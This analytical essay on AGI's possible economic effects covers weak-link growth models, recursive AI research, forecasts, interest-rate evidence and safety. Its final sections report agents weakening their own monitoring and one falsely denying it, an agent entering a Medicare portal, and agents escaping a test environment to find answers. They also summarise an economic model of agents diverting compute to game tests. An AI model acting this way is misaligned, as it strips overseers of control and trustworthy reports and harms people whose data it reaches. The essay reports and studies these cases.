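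Two features of the calculation make it look more pessimistic than it should. First, it holds the output of other tasks fixed, although some of the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces would become nurses or electricians and raise output in the remaining weak links. Second, Jones's example considers only having more of what software does today. Software that could run a hospital ward would take over tasks that currently count as nursing, so the gain would also depend on nursing's share of spending.

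The history of computing supports the basic idea. Jones points out that his phone contains about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the early 1970s, yet information technology still accounts for only a few percent of American income. If σ were well above 1, people should have shifted much more of their spending towards computing as its price collapsed.

### How quickly weak links could disappear

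Jones and Tonetti used the same framework to study past automation. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from giving a task to a machine that keeps improving. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had improved as they did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That figure ranges from 57 to more than 100 percent with other values for σ, so it is best read as "most of the growth". It also depends on data from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

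They then projected growth using a model in which automation raises output, a richer economy spends more on research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's updated figures from May 2026 put growth in this faster case at 13 percent in 2040.

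The fast version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which is far from what happened, so it is better read as a test of how much weak links can slow a growth explosion than as a forecast. Even with computer-like progress in every industry, the explosion takes about 40 years.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ (phi), the product of two effects. The first is how much a 1 percent increase in research eventually adds to the stock of ideas, which they put at about a third of a percent. The second is how much a 1 percent increase in ideas adds to output once machines, workers and investment have all responded. If Φ is 0.95, a 1 percent rise in output eventually leads to another 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and so on, for a total of 20 percent. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth accelerates without limit.

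The estimates are 0.95 for American business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. With population growth of 1 percent, a value of 0.95 implies that growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. The same formula gives 9 percent at 0.90, and growth explodes at 1. The inputs are so uncertain that no one could tell 0.95 from 1.05 using this data. The slow start is a much firmer result than the long-run outcome. In the slower version, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people.

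### The reply that automation will come sooner

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of this framework but rejects its timing. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and expects general-purpose robots around the same time. With those dates, the same model should produce growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links. Energy and other physical limits might then hold growth back.

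The blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, some of which end in 2017, can't reflect recent AI. The blogger's extrapolation from cognitive to physical work is less convincing. Benchmarks of software tasks are weak evidence of how well AI could do wiring, and the argument that robots now need mainly more data, more computing and ordinary engineering is based on a few demonstrations of dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for autonomous vehicles.

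A better argument against the case for slow growth is that an economy could perhaps keep growing while the amount of kindergarten teaching stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti instead treat every task as essential, including kindergarten teaching. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, which has to expand for output to keep growing, from accessory work, such as live performance or fine dining, which does not need to. If dementia care is accessory, people can keep providing it by hand without holding back growth. This would weaken the case for slow growth considerably, but Restrepo offers his lists only as possible examples, and nobody has measured how much of the economy falls into each category.

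Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more to what the model leaves out than to its dates. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the weak links, where the money would be. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that firms can add to, a feature that drives growth in Sytsma's Agent World. And it treats all ideas alike, so an improvement in AI that speeds up the next improvement in AI counts the same as a better recipe for cement. Jones and Tonetti published the fast version after Coey wrote, and it answers some of the complaint about pace, but it still lacks the feedback loop through AI research.

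### AI that speeds up its own development

AI could add to growth by doing research as well as ordinary work. The feedback is strongest in AI research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, those researchers can look for still better software.

Whether the loop takes off depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth economists usually write

new ideas per year = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

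where *R* is research effort, *A* is the existing stock of ideas, λ measures how much extra researchers add and φ how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. In the long run, doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas by a factor of 2^*r*, with *r* = λ ÷ (1 − φ). In AI research the ideas come back as effort, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers.

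If *r* = 0.7, doubling the research effort eventually makes software 1.6 times as efficient. That supplies 1.6 times as many AI researchers, who make software 1.4 times as efficient again. The multipliers keep shrinking, and the process ends with about 10 times the original effort. If *r* = 1.2, the multipliers are 2.3, then 2.7, then 3.3, and they keep growing without limit in the equation. An *r* below 1 therefore produces a level effect, possibly a very large one, while an *r* above 1 produces an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's figure for the economy as a whole is about one third, so AI research would need a much higher *r* than average to produce an explosion.

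Progress in one field can make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose doubling AI research effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^0.7 and, when the same AI researchers also work on chips, multiplies chip performance by 2^0.4. Neither field alone would produce explosive growth, but together they turn a doubling of effort into a 2^1.1, or 2.14-fold, increase, and the loop sustains itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies such networks of fields. Explosive growth requires strong enough combined feedback across all the loops, but no single field has to meet the condition alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a financial loop, in which the extra output from AI pays for more chips and data. This may ease the shortages that would otherwise stop the feedback.

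AI already helps improve AI, but this feedback alone does not show that an intelligence explosion is coming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet progress stayed roughly steady. AI systems doing research also need computing power for experiments and data for training, so these are weak links in research too. A million such systems sharing one cluster of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

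Adding more researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability. A simple model with perfectly interchangeable researchers implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let an AI company run more copies of the AI researchers it already has, while capability gains widen the range of research tasks that AI can do. If AI can do only 80 percent of the tasks in a research project, people must do the rest however many copies the company runs, so an intelligence explosion needs both kinds of progress.

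An explosion in AI software would also not by itself cause an explosion in GDP, because physical work such as building houses and washing patients would still have to be done. Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. How long that takes depends mostly on how good the new AI is at designing robots and how quickly factories can build them.

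Restrepo models long-run growth by assuming that AGI can do all work, including physical work, given enough computing power and energy. In the model, AI takes over all bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AGI also does science, technological progress changes speed, but output doesn't become infinite in finite time, so there is no singularity. Wages can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero because the rest of income keeps growing.

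By the estimates Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. An economy that grew that fast would be close to the 30 percent annual growth that many economists call explosive. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. Once computing is a large part of the economy, expanding it at that rate would require enormous amounts of power, land and machinery, and its growth might well slow.

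### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030 and describe what would have to happen for AI to have small, large or enormous effects. They work for or with Anthropic, which sells AI, but they don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios and claim that current data can't rule any of them out.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
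| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, unemployment in the model would be 3.8 percent and labour's share of income would be 60 percent. Cognitive workers, meaning people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up about 62 percent of the workforce.

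The GDP figures come from the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, AI can do 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of those, and the gain on each is 0.45 in log terms. Multiplying these three numbers by labour's 60 percent share gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in 14 percent more capital. The extreme scenario has 7.5 times as much AI use as the modest one and 2.7 times the gain per use (in log terms), so its effect on GDP is about 20 times as large.

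The effect on workers depends on the size of the gain, how often AI replaces people, how many new tasks it creates for them and how hard it is for an office worker to move into, say, nursing. The scenarios differ in all of these. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and everyone else's is about a third higher because their work now limits output. Labour's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so total labour income hardly changes and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

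The winners could in principle compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI and leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare, but no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

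The effect on average wages is less certain than the effect on GDP. In the extreme scenario, average wages rise by 9.7 percent if firms can add capital fairly easily. If capital is harder to expand, they fall by 9.2 percent, because chips and data centres become scarce and their owners receive a larger share of income.

To see what AGI could add, it is most useful to compare the scenario columns with each other. The substantial scenario is a reasonable picture of current AI improving quickly, and the economy in the extreme scenario is about 22 percent larger than in that one, not 32 percent. Even the extreme scenario falls short of AGI, since AI does just under half of today's cognitive work and no physical work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to a general audience, suggests that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves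 itself.

The 15.4 percent growth rate may not last. Much of it comes from AI spreading rapidly to new tasks, and this source of growth runs out once AI does all the cognitive work it can. A lasting increase in growth would have to come partly from faster research, and research barely speeds up in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research. AI therefore adds to research only by making the economy richer, and the extra discoveries take decades to add up. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

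That small figure follows from the model's design. In the model, research done by AI never improves AI itself, so any gains from self-improvement have to be included in the assumptions about how productive AI is. Korinek, who also co-wrote the paper on innovation networks, and his colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is probably a lower bound. More than one outside reviewer said the same, according to Anthropic, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

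The model also leaves out advances in robotics, financial crises, the fall in demand when people lose their jobs, and catastrophic risks. Robotics could add growth and the others could cause harm, so AGI could add more to the economy than the extreme scenario shows, or cause more harm.

### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with the 2.0 percent that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Halperin's figure of half a percentage point comes from this survey.

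The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. This scenario is closer to AGI than Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario because it includes physical work. The experts nevertheless forecast growth of only about 4 percent a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

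In these answers, highly capable AI adds about 1.5 points a year to a 2.5 percent forecast that already includes a good deal of AI progress. After 25 years, an economy growing at 4 percent would be about 44 percent larger than one growing at 2.5 percent. That gain is very large by historical standards but far below what Sytsma's average run or the Bayesian Investor post implies. The experts may be right that weak links will hold growth down, but they may also be anchoring on a century and a half in which growth stayed close to 2 percent through electricity, engines and computers. Nobody has a track record of forecasting what happens when machines overtake people at most work.

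Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. This fits the table of elasticities, where the same free cognitive work makes an economy 19 percent larger or more than three times as large, depending on σ. Two economists could agree that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030 and still differ by 10 percentage points or more about growth afterwards.

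## What present economic results can tell us about AGI and its risks

AI's effect on national output is still so small that ordinary data revisions could hide it. People who doubt that AGI will transform the economy treat this as support for their view, while people who expect a transformation say it is too early to tell. Both may be right, because the evidence may support the doubters only weakly. How strongly flat productivity supports them depends on how much more likely it is if AI's effects will stay modest than if they will grow large.

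### Flat statistics fit more than one future

Korinek and colleagues point out that AI has had fairly little effect on the labour market so far, even though people use it much more than before. They say this could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of an extreme change. Their model can't distinguish these possibilities in 2026, because all three of its scenarios start from the same estimates for the middle of that year and diverge mostly after 2027.

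Those starting estimates imply that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. AI can handle or help with about 14 percent of work tasks, and people use it on about 10 percent of those, which comes to 1.4 percent of all work. If AI raises productivity on that work by 0.30 to 0.45 in log terms, and labour earns 60 percent of income, TFP should be only 0.25 to 0.38 percent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call the 14 percent conservative, but doubling it would still leave the gain below 1 percent. Even someone who expects growth of 15 percent in 2030 should therefore expect today's statistics to show little effect from AI.

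A made-up example shows how far such statistics should move anyone's opinion. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have far-reaching economic effects within a couple of decades. Suppose also that muted data in 2026 are 80 percent likely if those effects are coming and 95 percent likely if they aren't. After seeing muted data, the person should put the chance at

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905, or about 27 percent.

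| What the 2026 data show | Likelihood if far-reaching effects are coming | Likelihood if they are not | Belief afterwards (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted effects | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| A clear surge | 20% | 5% | 63% |

A surge would have more than doubled the person's confidence, while the absence of one lowers it by only about three percentage points. This difference is reasonable because almost everyone expected no surge, so seeing none provides little new information.

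Repeating the calculation for four quarters, which would lower the 30 percent to 18, would count much the same evidence four times, because whatever hides AI's effect in one quarter, such as slow adoption, will probably hide it in the next. The data will become more informative as the forecasts diverge. If growth is still 2 percent in 2030, the extreme scenario will have been wrong, whatever anyone believed beforehand, but a forecast of AGI in 2040 could still be right.

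The result depends most on the 80 percent figure. Someone who thinks a coming transformation would probably have had visible economic effects by now might choose 40 percent instead, and would get 15 percent. The disagreement is mainly about how long it takes for more capable AI to raise output. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* supports the higher figure, at least for jobs, describing findings from current data as "necessarily weak signals about the future".

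### Why output lags behind capability

Better AI raises output only after firms have found uses for it, trained their staff, rewritten their procedures and decided who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3 percent a year, so an observer with modern statistics but only a few years of data might well have concluded that its effects were small.

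Someone who also accepts the productivity J-curve, in which the costs of reorganising hold down measured productivity at first, might raise the 80 percent in the example to 95. Muted data would then be equally likely in both worlds, and their belief would stay at 30 percent. The data wouldn't count against the optimists, but it wouldn't support them either, so they would do better to check whether firms are putting serious money and staff time into redesigning work around AI. If firms aren't, there is little reason to expect the later rise in productivity that the J-curve predicts.

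In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a more radical argument against using GDP to time AGI. He argued that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should care about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. That point could come before growth speeds up, in which case faster GDP growth would come too late to serve as a warning. For example, AI that was very good at research or hacking might give its owner a decisive lead, or gain one itself, while most firms were still running pilot projects.

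If Kokotajlo is right, unremarkable GDP figures are no reason to be either less or more worried about AGI. His argument doesn't show that AGI is dangerous, which would have to be established in some other way.

Revenue may be a faster indicator than GDP. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, the researcher Ege Erdil said that faster revenue growth than he had expected had changed his views more than any benchmark. In 2023 he guessed that leading labs might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about a decade. By 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029, and he had cut his estimate of when AI could do any remote job from about 40 years away to about 30. He considered progress in mathematics nearly irrelevant, because the economy employs few mathematicians and science has many other bottlenecks. According to Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a column for business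 readers, an OpenAI model has since proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Economic output hasn't visibly risen as a result, which is consistent with Erdil's view.

Revenue gives an earlier signal than GDP, but it measures demand for the AI that companies already sell, which could grow for years without AGI. AGI would not guarantee a growth explosion either. Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett, who expected faster progress, said he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30 percent a year. By his figures, a 50 percent chance of such AI by some date implies at most a 40 percent chance of explosive growth by then.

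### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see the lag as an argument against treating AGI as a turning point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which still allows it to transform society. They applied this to AGI a month later in their newsletter of the same name.

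They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property, because no capability threshold stands out from the others and the economic effects of any system depend on years of work by the people who adopt it. One could therefore call a system AGI only after seeing its effects. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

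Brockman's and Huang's declarations about Astra in September 2026 were announcements of this kind, though Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq. Productivity growth that quarter was ordinary, and nobody has found a break in the economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but a few weeks is far too short to test a theory about decades, and most of their opponents didn't expect an instant effect either.

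The prediction about safety has proved less accurate. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown vulnerabilities and break into well-protected systems by itself. That matters a great deal to anyone who runs a bank or a hospital network. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the cybersecurity finding matters but calling the model AGI adds nothing to it. That is a good argument against the label, but a weaker one against the possibility that several dangerous or valuable capabilities could arrive within a short time, since change can be fast without an official starting date.

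They also answer the fear of sudden mass unemployment by arguing that people are "a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers will move to tasks that it can't yet do. This describes past automation well, but it assumes that there will be enough such tasks. AI that learned new work as quickly as people do would be able to do those tasks too. The question about AGI is whether the past pattern will continue, so past diffusion alone can't settle it.

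Their position now includes an explicit exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself recursively. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that self-improvement is close because AI has advanced quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but much more slowly on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

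The distinction fits 2026 rather well. Machines can check proofs, but not most management, teaching or care. AI research is a mixture of the two kinds of work. An engineer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, and agents could improve a good deal through such measurable steps even if they still wrote poor papers. The exception may therefore be easier to trigger than the rejected papers suggest.

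After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay AI as Normal Technology surged. The disappointment seemed to support their view, but in a later guide they called the surge strange. One product release, whether disappointing or spectacular, should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

### What investors seem to expect

Financial markets offer a way round the lag, because investors care about the future and lose money if they misjudge it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out what they should do if they expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. Either way they save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. The simplest version is

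real interest rate = ρ + *g* ÷ σ

where *g* is the growth of consumption and ρ is impatience. Here σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time, which is a different quantity from the σ for tasks in the weak-links calculations. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk acts like extra impatience, so a 3 percent risk would add about 3 points.

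Real interest rates have not come close to 31 percent. The 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent in March 2026. On the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin described this as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI is probably decades away or because markets are badly wrong about it.

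These long-term rates show that investors as a group aren't confident of AGI soon, but they are compatible with a 10 percent chance of it, which is a lot if extinction is among the possible outcomes. Suppose investors think there is some chance that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, they will be either dead or so rich that the money means nothing to them. The bond is then valuable only in the remaining futures. A 10 percent chance cuts its price by 10 percent, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 points. A 50 percent chance adds about 2.3 points and a 90 percent chance about 8. Even a 2.3-point increase could be part of the rise in rates since 2021, though Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains most of that rise.

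Chow and colleagues support their theory with data on 89 countries, in which higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. The growth forecasts in such data differ by a few percentage points at most, so applying the result to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues also list cases where higher expected growth may not raise real rates. Uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

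*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measures how Treasury yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

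They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The crowd's expected date for AGI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. To check that this wasn't luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. In the shorter window of 15 trading days on either side, the random dates rarely showed a fall as large. The evidence is weaker over 30 days, and dropping some combinations of two or three releases makes the result insignificant. Some doubt is reasonable because there were so few events and Silicon Valley Bank failed four days before one of them.

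If the pattern is real, its direction is puzzling, because good news about AI should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those figures add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. For the second explanation to hold, investors in 2022 would have had to see at least a 2.93 percent yearly chance of such an outcome, or nearly 60 percent over 30 years, and then to have lowered their estimate. It is hard to believe that bond traders ever thought the chance was that high, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

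Interest rates are hard to read as forecasts of AGI, because two reasonable models by the same economist disagree about whether it would raise or lower them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The rate falls because the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets, while others fear for their wages and want safe assets. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds the opposite. In its model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth, and the expectation of transformative AI raises interest rates substantially.

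Another explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* uses official US budget estimates to show that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending. It estimates that an extra tenth of a point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points, easily enough to account for the observed fall. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around most releases, which weakens this explanation.

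*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by Björkegren, compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep private. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones, as Andrews and Farboodi report. Investors may be reacting to who will profit as well as to how capable the models are, though the pattern doesn't prove this. Yields around a release could therefore move in either direction whether or not investors expect AGI.

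The AI labs' investments show that some people with a lot at stake take AGI seriously, but not that those people think AGI is likely. In a discussion recounted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Korinek argued that employment data may be ambiguous but investment data are not, because the labs wouldn't make hundred-billion-dollar bets if they expected minor effects. But such a bet can be attractive even to someone who is 90 percent sure it will fail. A $100 billion project with a 10 percent chance of returning $1.5 trillion, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of $150 billion.

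Much of the investment would make sense without that 10 percent. Cloud companies can rent out data centres for ordinary AI, and a firm that fears losing customers to a rival may invest just to keep up. Halperin thinks something like the late-1990s internet boom, with fast growth in AI revenue but no explosive GDP growth, is entirely plausible. The companies' borrowing also pushes up interest rates, so treating the spending and the higher rates as separate signs of AGI probably counts the spending twice.

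### Weak links can slow gains and speed up harm

The evidence so far concerns benefits, and the evidence about danger has a different structure. Jones argues that the weak links that may slow AI's gains could also make harm come faster. In his example, a malicious user might turn an AI that surpasses people at software engineering on the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker would need to break only one link in a chain, not improve them all. The space shuttle Challenger is an example of one weak link causing a disaster. It exploded in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold (Conversable Economist, 2026, summarizing Jones's essay).

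The calculation in which unlimited free software raises output by only 2 percent can also put rough numbers on the asymmetry. Run the other way, with the same elasticity of 0.5 and everything else held fixed, it gives

output compared with today = 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 ÷ share of software still working).

Losing half of all software would lower output by 2 percent, about as much as infinite software would raise it. Losing 90 percent would lower output by 15 percent, and losing 99 percent would lower it by two thirds. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, losing 90 percent would lower output by about half. These figures are crude, and people would repair systems or fall back on paper. But they show how an industry can add little to output when it improves and still reduce output enormously when it fails.

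The weak links that protect jobs also hinder at least some kinds of attack. Someone who wants to release a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, however good the AI's advice is. Hacking, fraud and sabotage of digital systems can run entirely on computers and meet far fewer such obstacles, so the asymmetry is strongest for these attacks and weaker for weapons that someone has to build.

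In the Bayesian example, muted productivity gains are almost as likely if AI is becoming dangerous as if it isn't, because hospitals' slow adoption of AI doesn't stop an attacker from adopting it immediately. Low GDP gains should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Better evidence comes from examining the models and what they do. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, it also judged the company's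 monitoring weaker than it looked from outside.

METR's reason matters more than its verdict. If models are safe because they are well aligned, stronger models might be safe too, but if they are safe because they aren't yet able to do much damage, every improvement in capability makes them less safe, and a good record in 2026 is very little evidence about AGI.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but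 admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Sceptics aren't impressed by such cases. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the Stanford lecturer and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan discussed the Hugging Face incident, in which agents got out of a closed test environment and searched the internet for answers to the test. Kaplan can't rule out extinction by AI, just as he can't rule out an alien landing, but he sees no reason to worry about either. He also thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI, so his calm doesn't come from a low opinion of the technology.

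Kaplan is right that an agent cheating on a test is very different from one that wants to destroy anybody. The 19 cases also don't give a failure rate, since nobody outside the company knows how many million tasks went well. The comparison with aliens is still poor, because there is real evidence of agents getting past barriers that their makers expected to hold. The incidents don't establish that AGI would be catastrophic, but they make it harder to assume that control will come automatically with better products.

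### Does usefulness show that AI is safe?

Many people in business make that assumption, with some reason. Customers don't pay for agents that ignore instructions, so a company that wants revenue has to make its models do what people ask. In *AI #188*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, attributes a version of this view to Huang. According to Zvi, Huang sees safety as an engineering problem and expects the labs to solve it, just as chipmakers have to solve engineering problems with chips. The same issue reports that OpenAI had to pull a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, which gives Huang's view some support.

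Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, built an economic model of the idea. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until

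*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = reward from one more unit of diverted work

where *m* is the share of income that people can expect to keep after allowing for the chance of a disaster.

Market prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, and because the agent cares partly about profit, this gives it a reason to return some capacity to real work.

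Disaster risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that more diversion makes a large common loss more likely, and that the loss reduces profits but does not affect the agent's test scores. In an invented example with no risk, a unit of useful work earns 10 and the reward for the next diverted unit is 100 ÷ (5 + units already diverted), so the agent diverts 5 units. With a 40 percent chance of losing half of all output, *m* falls to 0.8, useful work is worth only 8 to the agent, and the agent diverts 7.5 units before any change in wages. The extra diversion raises the risk again. Under some conditions, the economy can settle into either a good state with little diversion or a bad state with a lot.

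Firms in the model also tend to build too much AI capacity, because each one ignores the risk that its agents add for everybody else. Shifting some money from capacity to checking the agents' work can leave people better off, but only if firms do it together. When Pinter extends the model to two industries, the market can build too little capacity in one of them, so the model doesn't support a general rule against AI investment.

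With plausible values, Pinter's central estimate gives one stable outcome, with little diversion and little added risk "for now". However, Pinter got those values by asking leading AI models, whose opinions are weak evidence of how far AI misbehaves. The estimates matter less than the main assumption, which is that the agent's aims include its owner's profit. Prices restrain the agent only for that reason. Without that aim, it diverts everything, whatever happens to wages.

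The model also covers only losses that the economy survives. Investors can punish a company for a data breach by selling its shares, but they could not do this after human extinction. A company that slightly raises the risk of extinction to get ahead of its rivals will therefore see the benefit in its accounts but not the harm. Commercial success is good evidence that an AI behaves well where customers can see its behaviour and care about it. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that looks like success, such as cheating on tests, or about harm to outsiders, such as the people whose records were in the Medicare portal.

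Narayanan and Kapoor reach a calmer conclusion for a different reason. They argue that people who worry about catastrophe confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is what it can bring about with the access, money and permissions it has. A brilliant adviser with no bank account or passwords has great capability but little power. Once we distinguish the two, they say, we have no reason to expect a point after which humanity can't stay in control.

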